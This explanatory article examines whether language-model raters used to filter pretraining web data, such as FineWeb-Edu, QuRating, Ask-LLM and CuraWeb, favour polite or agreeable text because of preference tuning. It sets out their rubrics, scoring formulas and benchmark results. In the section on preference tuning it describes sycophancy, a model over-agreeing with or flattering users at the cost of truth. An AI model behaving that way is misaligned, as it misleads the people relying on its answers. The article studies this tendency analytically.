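# Can language models' quality ratings of pretraining data be trusted if the raters are tuned to be polite?

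## What pretraining filters do and why the rater's own training might matter

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and developers throw out most of what they collect there. In recent years they have used other language models to help decide what stays. The developer gives a model a document along with a rubric, meaning written criteria, and asks for a score; a model in this job is a rater. Many raters are chat assistants, and the makers of chat assistants tune them towards answers that people preferred. People tend to like courtesy and agreement as well as truth. So the assistants may come out of that tuning with a taste for agreeable text, and their ratings may pass the taste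 on to whatever model learns from the surviving documents. ("Taste" here means nothing more than a regular tilt in the scores.)

### What a web crawl contains

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, an archive that a nonprofit has been building since 2008 with a crawler, a program that follows links and stores the pages it reaches. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes uncompressed. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), Baack reports that more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, came from the archive. He also stresses that it is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Its founder wanted to give small companies and researchers the kind of data that only search engines had, and did not plan for it to be used to train language models.

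Much of a web crawl is hardly prose. *FLUX* (2026) documents, line by line, a cleaning pipeline that deletes cookie banners, counts of likes and shares, navigation trails, and stray lines such as "items in cart" and "Follow us". Crawls also contain advertisements, error messages, lists of search keywords, pornography and hate speech. Many pages are copies, because mirrors and aggregators repeat the same page under many addresses and the crawler itself can store a page twice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the company behind the open model Beam, started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies, before any judgement of quality. Even *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which takes only public-domain and openly licensed text, loses most of its web pages, with the part from Common Crawl shrinking from 51.1 million documents to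 6.9 million.

Developers discard so much text because a training run uses a fixed number of tokens, and each token from a cookie banner takes the place of other text. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes a 15-trillion-token open web corpus, counts text as lower quality if it lowers the performance of a model trained on it, and adds that people cannot always recognise quality by looking at a document. This definition does not mention truth, so a filter could be excellent by this standard and still be a poor guide to which pages are accurate. Trusting the ratings can therefore mean trusting them to identify text that improves the model or trusting them to identify text that is accurate.

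### Filtering before language models rated text

Developers first cleaned web crawls with hand-written rules, and they still do. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists typical ones. A rule from Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, keeps a page only if it has between 50 and 100,000 words. Other rules require an average word length of 3 to 10 characters and no more than 30% duplicated lines. FineWeb requires more than 12% of lines to end in punctuation. C4, a Google corpus from 2019, left out every page with a word from a public list of obscenities. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites full of machine-generated text, uses a similar repetition rule, which rejects a page if its most common two-word sequence accounts for more than a fifth of its characters.

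Such rules take little compute, and anyone can read them. They catch a page that repeats "cheap flights" two hundred times, but they also catch mathematics and code, which do not look like ordinary prose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that, for this reason, Beam's developers sorted technical pages into separate streams before filtering. The rules do not test whether a page is correct.

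Perplexity filters go a step further and use a small language model. The developer trains it on text that everyone assumes to be clean, typically Wikipedia, and then measures how badly it predicts each crawled page. For a page of N tokens the measure is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 50 means the small model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 50 equally likely tokens. The developer sets a cutoff and drops pages above it. Garbled text has high perplexity, as it should, but dialect, slang and verse can too, just because they are unlike an encyclopaedia.

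The third method is a classifier that learns to tell a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the reference sets behind several well-known models. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a collection called WebText. For PaLM, Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. EleutherAI, a research group, used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Baack notes that it set the similarity threshold to get a dataset of the size it needed. Longpre and colleagues warn that "quality" here is only the name of the classifier's label. It does not mean that a human reader would find the page good.

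Older filters were not neutral about tone either. A filter that selects pages resembling Wikipedia favours a calm page over one that reads like a forum quarrel, regardless of what the pages claim. The comparison is therefore between two biased filters, but the source of a language model rater's bias is harder for outsiders to find. Anyone can open Wikipedia and see what a Wikipedia classifier favours, whereas a rater's preferences come from its own training, and developers seldom publish the relevant part. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

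Developers began using language models as raters because neither rules nor resemblance to Wikipedia captures what they want, which is often something like "would this help a student?". They can ask a chat model that question almost unchanged. Hugging Face used Llama-3-70B-Instruct this way to build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. *QuRating* (2024) used GPT-3.5-turbo, with a short instruction telling it that it was a helpful assistant, and left the effect of other assigned personalities on the model's judgements to future work.

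### How preference tuning could teach a taste for agreeable text

A base model has only been pretrained. It continues text in the style of its training data, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) contrasts this imitation with the helpful, honest and harmless behaviour that people want from an assistant. Instruction tuning closes part of this gap by training the base model on example requests with suitable responses. It doesn't require anyone to compare answers, and the example responses can be plain in tone. Preference tuning then trains the model towards responses that people preferred, or that a model predicts they would prefer.

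*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a model family whose training stages are all public. Ettinger and colleagues pretrain a base model, train it on example responses, tune it on pairs of better and worse responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finish with reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Two things make the effect of preference tuning harder to isolate. A released model with "Instruct" in its name has often had both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so comparing it with its base model mixes the effects of the two. The base model may also have already seen instruction data, as in *Olmo 3*, where Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included it in the last part of base training.

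The preference data come from a simple routine. As Lambert describes it, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, perhaps on an eight-point scale that allows no ties, and the developer usually reduces the mark to a plain win or loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference tuning, a reward model then learns to assign each answer a number *r* such that

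P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The assistant then trains towards answers with a high *r*. (DPO skips the separate reward model but rests on the same equation.)

Suppose, as a simplification, that *r* depends only on how correct and how courteous an answer is, with weights α and β respectively. A courteous wrong answer then beats a blunt correct one whenever β times its lead in courtesy exceeds α times its deficit in correctness. The size of β depends on the pairs. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct; it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and sometimes both answers are right or both are wrong. In this two-part model, such pairs carry information only about β, not α. Pairs where the annotator cannot tell which answer is right also shift the weight toward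 courtesy. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data.

This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. Lambert defines sycophancy as over-agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the cost of truthfulness, and traces it to human habits that annotators' instructions often fail to anticipate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says that the developers of an early assistant did not expect the method to be the best route to honesty. Still, β does not have to be large, and a developer can raise α by hiring experts, requiring fact-checking, or building pairs in which the preferred answer to a mathematics problem is always the correct one. How much courtesy counts in a given model has to be measured.

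### Three things "tuned for politeness" can mean

Consider two invented web pages about the seasons. The courteous one reads:

> What a lovely thing to wonder about! Many thoughtful people have asked why summer is warm. The Earth travels a little closer to the Sun in summer and drifts away again in winter. Thank you so much for reading.

The blunt one reads:

> No, it isn't distance. The Earth is closest to the Sun in January, in the middle of the northern winter, which you could have looked up. The axis tilts by about 23 degrees, so in summer your half gets a higher sun and longer days. Stop repeating this.

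If a rater scored a courteous but incorrect page higher than a blunt, correct one, a critic might say the rater had been tuned to be polite. That could mean several things.

A rater tuned to be polite could give a text a tone bonus, meaning extra points for a courteous or agreeable manner beyond what its content earns. Researchers could test for this by rewriting a blunt page in a kinder tone, without changing any facts, and checking whether its score rises.

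It could also mean a bonus for agreement. The courteous page tells many readers what they already believe, and the blunt page contradicts them. In a conversation, agreeing too readily with the user is called sycophancy. A web page has no user, so the nearest equivalent is agreement with a typical reader or with majority opinion, which a page can express in any tone. Comparing ratings of two equally civil pages, one for the popular view and one against it, would separate this bonus from the tone bonus.

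It could also mean a penalty for offensive text. The blunt page is curt but hardly offensive. With a slur added, it would fit Longpre and colleagues' definition of toxic text, which covers profane, explicit, insulting or threatening content. Many developers deliberately impose this penalty with a separate filter, so a rater that also applies it may be doing what its owner wants. *Aligning language models with human preferences* gives a toxic-text classifier as an example of a stand-in for human preference, which shows how easily the word "preference" can refer to this meaning and obscure the others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) instead examines toxicity, emotional tone and politeness as separate features of one set of human preferences.

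The edits above change none of the facts about the Earth's orbit, so they don't affect accuracy. But if rude web pages are wrong more often than civil ones, a rater that marks down rudeness is using a crude but real cue to accuracy, and a rubric about teaching children might reasonably reward patience. The seasons pair shows only that tone and accuracy can diverge, not how often they do on real pages.

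### The five claims

The concern as a whole is a chain, and each link has to hold.

1. Preference tuning creates the taste. A model scores agreeable text higher after preference tuning than before it, with the content equal. If base models show the same tilt, the taste came from somewhere else, perhaps from the web itself.

2. The taste carries over to rating web documents. Preference tuning deals with answers to a user's question. A model that scores or compares such answers is a judge, and as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes, developers use models of human preference both as judges and as reward models. A rater has a different task, with a document that answers nobody in particular and a rubric that may ask only about educational value. A fault in judges makes the same fault in raters plausible, no more.

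3. The taste survives in the filter classifier. Running a large rater over billions of pages costs too much, so developers have it score a sample and then train a small, cheap model on those scores to do the rest. That small model might miss the tone bonus because it is too subtle to learn. It might also exaggerate it, since "thank you for reading" is easier to detect than a sound explanation.

4. The taste changes which documents stay. A filter keeps documents above a threshold, and a tone bonus matters only close to it. With a threshold of 3 and a bonus of 0.3, a page whose content is worth 2.8 gets in and a page worth 1.5 stays out however charming it is. The damage therefore depends on how many pages lie just below the line, and, where the developer keeps a fixed amount of text, on which pages they push out.

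5. The trained model is worse for it. The fair comparison is with a model trained on text from an equally good filter that lacks the taste, since almost any sensible filter beats none. "Worse" also needs a measure. Developers mostly use downstream benchmarks, tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across school and professional subjects) that they give to the finished model, and a loss of blunt but accurate pages might not show up there.

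Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all of them are true at about one in three. If only the last claim is false, so that the rater's taste changes which documents stay but the trained model is no worse, a developer can keep using the filter but still should not read its scores as a measure of accuracy.

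## How a language model's rating becomes a filter

A rater produces text, but a filter needs a number for every page in the crawl. Developers turn the text into numbers in several ways, and the method affects how much a small bias in the rater's scores can change which pages are kept. It also affects where the bias could come from, since a rater may mark down a rude page because of its own tuning or because the developer told it to.

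### The probability of "yes"

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, ask a language model a single question about each text and never read its answer. The question in their method, Ask-LLM, is whether the text contains an informative signal for pretraining a large language model. The prompt goes on to define an informative text as one that is well formatted, has "some usable knowledge of the world" and contains nothing "harmful, racist, sexist, etc." Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score is the probability it gives to "yes":

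score = P("yes" | the prompt with the text in it)

Sachdeva and colleagues rank the texts by this score and keep the top share, anywhere from 10% to 80% of C4 in their experiments.

Filtering by the probability of "yes" was meant to correct mistakes that perplexity filters make. A perplexity filter can keep a page that repeats one phrase endlessly, because repetition is easy to predict, and reject a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester because its word combinations are rare. In the paper's examples, the "yes" probability sorts both kinds of page correctly. But the rater has to run on every text in the collection, and the score is hard to interpret because it measures the model's confidence in "yes", not the value of the text. The score also combines formatting, knowledge and offensiveness, so a score of 0.4 doesn't show which of them was the problem.

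The raters in Ask-LLM are Flan-T5 models of five sizes, which Google tuned on Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The worry about politeness assumes that raters have had preference tuning, but these had only instruction tuning. Their prompt does, however, rule out offensive text.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Data Selection with Language Models for Mathematical Texts*, go further and use a base model, Alibaba's Qwen-72B. Their method, AutoDS, reads the model's logits, the raw numbers it computes for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Only two of them count:

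score = exp(logit of YES) / ( exp(logit of YES) + exp(logit of NO) )

The prompt contains two questions, whether the text shows mathematical intelligence and whether it is suitable for the model's own education in mathematics. AutoDS multiplies the two scores. A page that scores 0.9 on both gets 0.81, and a page that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09, so a high score on one question can't make up for a low score on the other.

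Two of the low-scoring texts that Zhang and colleagues print are polite. One is a Wikipedia message that welcomes a newcomer, explains that an editor has reverted their change, and thanks them. The other is a short forum comment about a reply that said "Thanks!". Both scored around 0.00001, compared with 0.946 for a passage about multiplying matrices. An older classifier for mathematical web pages gave the two polite texts 0.61 and 0.83. Politeness evidently isn't enough to earn a high score for a page with no mathematics, but it might still raise the score of a page that has some.

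Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoid instruction tuning and preference tuning, though for reasons that have little to do with tone. They think that collecting human labels is unnecessary and that people may be worse than the models at judging mathematics. They also describe language models as free from human biases, which is hard to accept for models that learned from text people wrote. Their prompt begins by telling the base model that it is ChatGPT, which encourages it to answer as a preference-tuned assistant would, to the extent that it has seen such answers. That line would need to be removed before AutoDS could serve as an example of rating without preference tuning.

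### Points for educational value

AutoDS took about 3,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $10,000, to score 11.26 million documents. This is much cheaper than using human experts, which Zhang and colleagues estimate would cost a dollar a document. But at AutoDS's rate, scoring a crawl of ten billion pages would take more than two and a half million GPU-hours.

Hugging Face avoided this cost for FineWeb-Edu by having a large model rate a sample and training a small one to imitate it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, drew 460,000 random pages from a single Common Crawl release and gave each to Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a rubric. Llama writes a justification of up to 100 words and then a total from 0 to 5. The points add up:

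- 1 point if the page has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements;
- another if it touches on matters relevant to education, even in a disorganised or incoherent way;
- a third if it is appropriate for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula;
- a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with a clear and consistent style;
- a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching, with detailed reasoning and an easy style.

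Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that adding up points worked best. They aimed the rubric at primary and middle school to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

Penedo and colleagues then trained a filter classifier on 410,000 of the labels. The classifier starts from an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a long list of numbers that reflect its content. They left the embedding model unchanged and trained only a weighted sum of those numbers to predict Llama's score. The classifier can therefore reproduce any tone bonus in Llama's scores only if the embedding already reflects tone or something that goes along with it, such as the difference between a lesson and a forum thread.

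Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. Penedo and colleagues rounded its scores to whole numbers and discarded every page below 3, or below about 2.5 in unrounded scores. They had tested other thresholds by training small models on the resulting data. The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens are less than 9% of FineWeb.

The small model misses many of the pages that the large one rates highly. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* has counts for 46,867 pages that Llama had labelled and that Hugging Face held back from training. Llama gave 4,339 of them a score of 3 or more. The classifier passed 2,679 of these and missed 1,660, or 38%. It also passed 834 pages that Llama had scored 2 or lower. The card, like the paper, reports an F1 score of 82% for the decision to keep or discard. F1 combines the share of wanted pages that a classifier finds with the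 share of its finds that are right. For the pages worth keeping, the counts in the card give an F1 of only 68%. The published 82% seems to be an average of that figure and the 97% for pages worth discarding, which are far more numerous and easier to get right.

Nearly all the disagreement is close to the threshold. Of the 834 pages that the classifier accepted despite a Llama score below 3, 764 had a 2. Llama gave 10,322 pages a 2, more than twice as many as it gave 3 or above. An extra half point, for whatever reason, could therefore make a large difference to what the filter accepts. We can't tell from the counts whether tone helps a page pass. Hugging Face warns that the classifier may overfit to academic-looking content at the higher scores, and that biases in the labelling model can affect the classifier's judgements.

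### Comparing texts in pairs

Scores out of five depend on the rater using the scale the same way on every page. *QuRating* instead shows GPT-3.5-turbo two texts and asks which has more of some quality. In a small trial, its developers ranked ten documents by writing style and compared GPT-3.5's ranking with their own. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-3.5 reached 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10.

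GPT-3.5 compared pairs of texts on four separate questions: which has the more polished and beautiful style, which has more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which takes more expertise to understand. For each question, it judged 250,000 pairs several times each, in both orders because language models tend to favour a text for its position in the prompt. The result for each pair is *p*, the share of answers in which GPT-3.5 chose B over A.

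The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns these proportions into a score *s* for each text:

P(B chosen over A) = σ( s(B) − s(A) )

If GPT-3.5 picks B 73% of the time, B's score is 1 higher than A's, and an even split means that the scores are equal. Since nobody can compare every pair in a crawl, a 1.3-billion-parameter model learns to predict *s* from the text alone, by minimising

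loss = − p · log σ( s(B) − s(A) ) − (1 − p) · log σ( s(A) − s(B) )

averaged over the pairs. This is the mathematics of the reward models in RLHF, with a language model in the annotator's place. So if GPT-3.5 came out of its own preference tuning with a tone bonus, the developers fit a second model to the preferences of a model that was itself fitted to preferences.

*QuRating* has no threshold. The developers draw documents at random without putting any back, and the chance of drawing document *i* rises with its score:

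P(i) ∝ exp( s(i) / T )

*T* is the sampling temperature. When it is close to zero, only the top-scoring documents get in. When it is very large, every document has the same chance of getting in. The developers recommend *T* = 2 because taking only the top documents produced weaker models than random selection did.

Here, a tone bonus gives every courteous page in the corpus a small advantage, whereas in FineWeb-Edu it flips the decision for pages near the threshold. Suppose GPT-3.5 picked the more courteous of two otherwise equal texts 60% of the time. The courteous text would then score about 0.4 higher, and at *T* = 2 it would be about 22% more likely to be chosen on any one draw.

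### Rubrics with several dimensions

Later pipelines score each document on many criteria. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on fourteen criteria, at a cost of $13,858, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reproduce the ratings. They prefer single ratings to pairs partly because *N* documents need *N* ratings, whereas comparing every document with every other takes *N*(*N* − 1) comparisons. However, QuRating's developers compared only a sample of the possible pairs, which weakens this argument.

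Peng and colleagues collected the 2% of documents with the highest perplexity and the 2% with the lowest, asked GPT-4 why they were so hard or so easy to predict, and refined its explanations into thirteen criteria, including coherence, originality, professionalism and sensitivity. They added an overall score as a fourteenth. Because GPT-4 helped write the criteria and also applied them, its tuning could influence the result at both stages.

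Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate 500,000 documents for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and again trained small models on the labels. They then had to decide how much each score should count, which most developers settle by judgement. In Meta-rater, a page's total is a weighted sum,

Q(page) = w₁q₁(page) + w₂q₂(page) + … + w₂₅q₂₅(page)

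in which the 25 scores *q* include simple statistics such as the number of sentences. Zhuang and colleagues try many random sets of weights, train a small language model on the pages that each set selects, and measure how well that model predicts a validation set, a body of text kept aside for the purpose. A regression on these trials then suggests the best weights. If a rater had a taste for courteous pages, this procedure could shrink its influence, but only if courteous pages made the small models worse at predicting the validation text. A validation set full of courteous prose would have the opposite effect.

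CuraWeb, a two-trillion-token corpus that developers at the Chinese company Meituan described in July 2026, uses its quality scores in two stages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents for writing, coherence, completeness, logicality, safety, knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning. GPT-4o gave its reasons before its scores. The researchers then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the labels.

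In the filtering stage, a page that falls below the threshold on writing, coherence, completeness or safety is out, however good the rest of it is. This cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues add up the scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, and discard pages with a total of 1 or less. Here a page can compensate for weak reasoning with useful instructions. They combine the total with a measure of how unlike other pages the page is, at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, rescale the result to a number *x* between 0 and 1, and sample with

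P(page) ∝ xⁿ · σ( k(x − a) )

The exponent *n* favours the highest scorers. The other factor is a soft threshold around *a*, and *k* sets its sharpness. In this design, a tone bonus on writing could help a page pass the filter but could not make up for a failure on safety or completeness. A tone bonus on educational value could offset a low score elsewhere.

### Reference answers instead of ratings

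DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a 2024 project for comparing ways of filtering the same crawl. Its best-known filter is a fastText classifier, a very small model that adds up learned weights for the words and short phrases on a page, and it uses no rater. As with the older Wikipedia classifiers, the developers trained it to tell a reference set from ordinary web pages, and they kept roughly the top tenth of what it scored. Unlike theirs, its reference set combines popular explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five with a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4.

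GPT-4, a preference-tuned model, wrote the reference answers for this filter, but it does not rate pages or follow a rubric. The classifier favours pages whose wording resembles those answers. If the answers contain many courteous stock phrases that ordinary web pages lack, those phrases can directly raise a page's score. To remove this bias, the developers would have to change the reference answers, because changing the prompt would not be enough.

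In 2026, Li and colleagues described corpora built with selective filters, such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, as the core of pretraining data for language models, and they used both as baselines. According to Penedo and colleagues, even before FineWeb-Edu, the developers of Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 had trained classifiers on model-written labels to select educational content for their own unpublished corpora. Llama 3, which rated the text for FineWeb-Edu, had therefore learned from text selected by a similar filter.

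DataMan, Meta-rater and CuraWeb all follow FineWeb-Edu's method, in which a large chat model labels a sample and a small model rates the rest. Some newer ratings also include older ones. Meta-rater's 25 scores include FineWeb-Edu's educational value, all four of QuRating's scores, and a measure of resemblance to the mathematical corpus that Zhang and colleagues built with AutoDS. Any bias GPT-3.5 had in 2023 can therefore affect a corpus selected with Meta-rater in 2026. It is harder to establish how many of the open models released in 2025 and 2026 depend on each filter, because many developers publish a model's weights but not its pretraining data.

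### Reading the rubrics

Most of these raters are chat models. Meta says it tuned its Llama 3 Instruct models with human feedback for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI has described preference tuning for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The companies do not document the training of every dated version, such as the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5-turbo used in QuRating, so a "yes" in the table is based on the model's family.

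| Pipeline | Rater | Preference-tuned? | What the rubric covers | Truth as a criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-LLM | Flan-T5, five sizes | No, instruction-tuned only | Formatting, usable knowledge, absence of harmful, racist or sexist content | No |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Yes | Usefulness for teaching children, coherence, clear style | No |
| QuRating | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | Style, facts and trivia, educational value, required expertise | No, though one question counts facts |
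| AutoDS | Qwen-72B, base model | No, but the prompt calls it ChatGPT | Mathematical intelligence, suitability for learning mathematics | No |
| DataMan | GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | Yes | Fourteen criteria, including coherence, originality and sensitivity | Unclear; one criterion has the name "Accuracy" |
| Meta-rater | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | Professionalism, readability, reasoning, cleanliness | No |
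| CuraWeb | GPT-4o | Yes | Nine dimensions, including safety and practical helpfulness | Not as a dimension |
| DCLM | None | GPT-4, which wrote many of the reference answers, was | No rubric | No |

The last column is the most striking for anyone who hopes to use the ratings as a guide to accuracy. FineWeb-Edu's rubric, which Penedo and colleagues print in full, awards up to five points without using the word "true" or "correct". Ask-LLM's phrase "usable knowledge of the world" comes a little closer to requiring accuracy, since a false belief is not strictly knowledge, but the prompt does not tell the rater to check whether the page is accurate.

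QuRating's question about facts is about quantity, though it sounds like a test of accuracy. Its developers added the word "trivia" because it helped GPT-3.5 choose facts about niche topics and fictional worlds, so a page listing the kings of an invented country could score very well. The name of DataMan's "Accuracy" criterion could refer to correct claims or correct wording. GPT-4 derived DataMan's criteria by explaining why some documents are easy to predict and others hard, but many false statements are easy to predict.

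CuraWeb's rubric comes closest to rating whether a text is true. A page gets 0 for logicality if it has contradictions, fallacies or unsupported claims, and the description of a 1 for knowledge includes the words "factually adequate". But neither criterion does much to protect accuracy. The descriptions of a 2 and a 3 for knowledge cover depth, terminology and originality, but not facts. The paper's introduction includes logic as part of writing quality, but in the detailed account of the pipeline, the filter and the sampler use only the eight dimensions other than logicality. Li and colleagues report that their filter rejects pages mainly for problems of form, such as garbled or fragmentary text, and not for factual errors.

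The two invented pages about the seasons, one courteous but mistaken and the other blunt but correct, both introduce a school topic in clear sentences, so they should score about the same on FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The blunt page contains more reasoning, but it also tells readers to stop repeating a mistake, which a rater might consider inappropriate for a classroom. CuraWeb's safety dimension would not count against the blunt page, because it covers things like pornography, gambling, drugs and violence, not rudeness. The practical helpfulness scale would not favour the courteous page either. Its name recalls the "helpful assistant" of preference tuning, but it rewards step-by-step instructions and concrete examples, so a curt repair manual could get full marks.

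A rater might still give the courteous but false page a low score for "educational value" without being told to. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has presumably read many explanations of the seasons, so it could recognize that this one is wrong and therefore of little use for teaching. How often raters do this would have to be measured. Even if they did it reliably, a small classifier would have to learn to do the same from their scores, and it has far less room for facts about astronomy. FineWeb-Edu's classifier computes a weighted sum over a fixed embedding, so it can learn that a page looks like a science lesson much more easily than it can learn that the lesson is wrong.

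The wording of a rubric also affects how much the rater's tuning can matter. When a criterion is specific, such as Ask-LLM's ban on racist and sexist content, the developer has decided what to exclude, and a model with no preference tuning, such as Flan-T5, would exclude it too. So if an Ask-LLM filter drops pages full of slurs, that isn't evidence that preference tuning made the rater favor politeness. Vague criteria leave more to the rater's judgment. FineWeb-Edu's rubric doesn't specify whether "appropriate for educational use" means that the content suits the age group or that the author is polite, and QuRating's "polished and beautiful" is even vaguer.

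If a filter discarded too many blunt pages, the cause could therefore be either the rubric's instructions or the chat model's tuning. A developer could test the instructions by rewriting the rubric to say that tone should not count, then having the same model rate the same pages again. To test the tuning, the developer could keep the rubric and replace the chat model with its base version. Neither test is possible for DCLM's filter, so the developer would have to rewrite the reference answers in a plainer tone and train the classifier again.

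## Whether models trained on highly rated text perform better

Developers usually defend a filter by training models on what it keeps. They select two sets of text from one web crawl in different ways, train a model of the same size and design on the same number of tokens from each, and give both models the same tests. Since only the text differs, a gap in the scores must come from the text or from chance. To reduce the effect of chance, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, with different random samples and different starting weights, and averaged the scores.

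These experiments use small models because every comparison takes at least two training runs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CuraWeb, tested whether results from small models predict results from larger ones. They compared ten ways of building a dataset at several model sizes. Scores at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with scores at 6.9 billion, and even at 412 million parameters the correlation was 0.84. A small experiment therefore predicts fairly well which filter will perform best at seven billion parameters, though commercial models are larger still.

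Most of the evidence comes from English web text. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack et al., 2025) extends it to 13 European languages, and *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec et al., 2026) covers French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima et al., 2025) tests several filters on Python code by further pretraining a finished base model. The table gives one central comparison from each study.

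| Study | Model size | Training tokens | Text kept | Compared with | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and colleagues | 800 million | 524 billion | Top 20% of C4 | All of C4 | MMLU 43.6 against 40.7 |
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.71 billion | 350 billion | Under 9% of FineWeb | FineWeb | MMLU 37 against 33, ARC 57 against 46 |
| *QuRating* | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | About 12% of the corpus, weighted towards educational value | A random 12% | Ten-task average 46.7 against 45.0 |
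| Li and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | Top 10% by resemblance to GPT-4 answers and Reddit explanations | Top 10% by resemblance to Wikipedia | 22-task score 41.0 against 35.7 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | About 5% of the corpus | A random sample of the same size | Eight-task average 47.0 against 43.8 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2 billion | 14 or 27 billion per language | 16% fewer tokens than the rules keep | Text filtered by rules | 7.2% higher, in relative terms |
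| Fujii and colleagues | 8 billion | 50 billion more | Python files with a rating of 6 or more out of 10 | Files that pass an automatic style checker | Less than 1 point higher |
| Turki and colleagues | 1 billion | 103 billion | Highest-scoring Chinese pages | Unfiltered Chinese pages | 13-task average 42.4 against 40.2 |

The scores are easy to misread. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Li and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each accuracy *a* with the score from guessing, *g*:

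centred accuracy = (a − g) / (1 − g)

On centred accuracy, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. FineWeb-Edu's improvement on MMLU from 33% to 37% is then a rise from 0.11 to 0.16, a 50% increase. The 22-task score in the table, which Li and colleagues call CORE, is the average centred accuracy multiplied by 100.

### Gains over unfiltered text

The unfiltered text in these comparisons, FineWeb, had already been cleaned with several sets of rules and stripped of many duplicates, so the gains from FineWeb-Edu come on top of that cleaning. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu also learned faster, reaching 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model of the same size trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion.

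Sachdeva and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing should train on everything once or twice, or on the best part many times. They trained every model on 524 billion tokens. C4 holds 184 billion, so a model with the full corpus went through it almost three times, while a model with the top fifth saw each page more than 14 times. They measured success by how far the selection closed the gap to the next-larger model:

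over-scaling = average over tasks of 100 × (selected − full) / (larger − full)

Here "selected" and "full" are the scores of the same-sized model trained on the selected text and on all of C4, and "larger" is the score of the next size up trained on all of C4. For the 800-million-parameter model, over-scaling was 33% with Ask-LLM's top 20% and −6.5% with a random 20%. For the 60-million-parameter model, the gain from Ask-LLM was only 4.2%. Training on the selected text still gave better results than training on the full corpus when Sachdeva and colleagues rejected 90% of it, and with the top 60% the 800-million-parameter model reached its results up to 70% faster.

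These figures are averages over 111 tasks, and results on single tests can differ. On MMLU, training on the fifth of C4 that Ask-LLM selected raised the score from 40.7 to 43.6, but a random fifth raised it to 43.3, so almost all of the improvement would have appeared without a rater. The choice of text did matter on the question-answering tasks. The model trained on the full corpus scored 73.0, compared with 70.1 for the random fifth and 77.1 for the Ask-LLM fifth. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the Ask-LLM model came last of the three. A gain on a single benchmark therefore doesn't show that a rater chose well unless it is compared with the result from a random sample of the same size.

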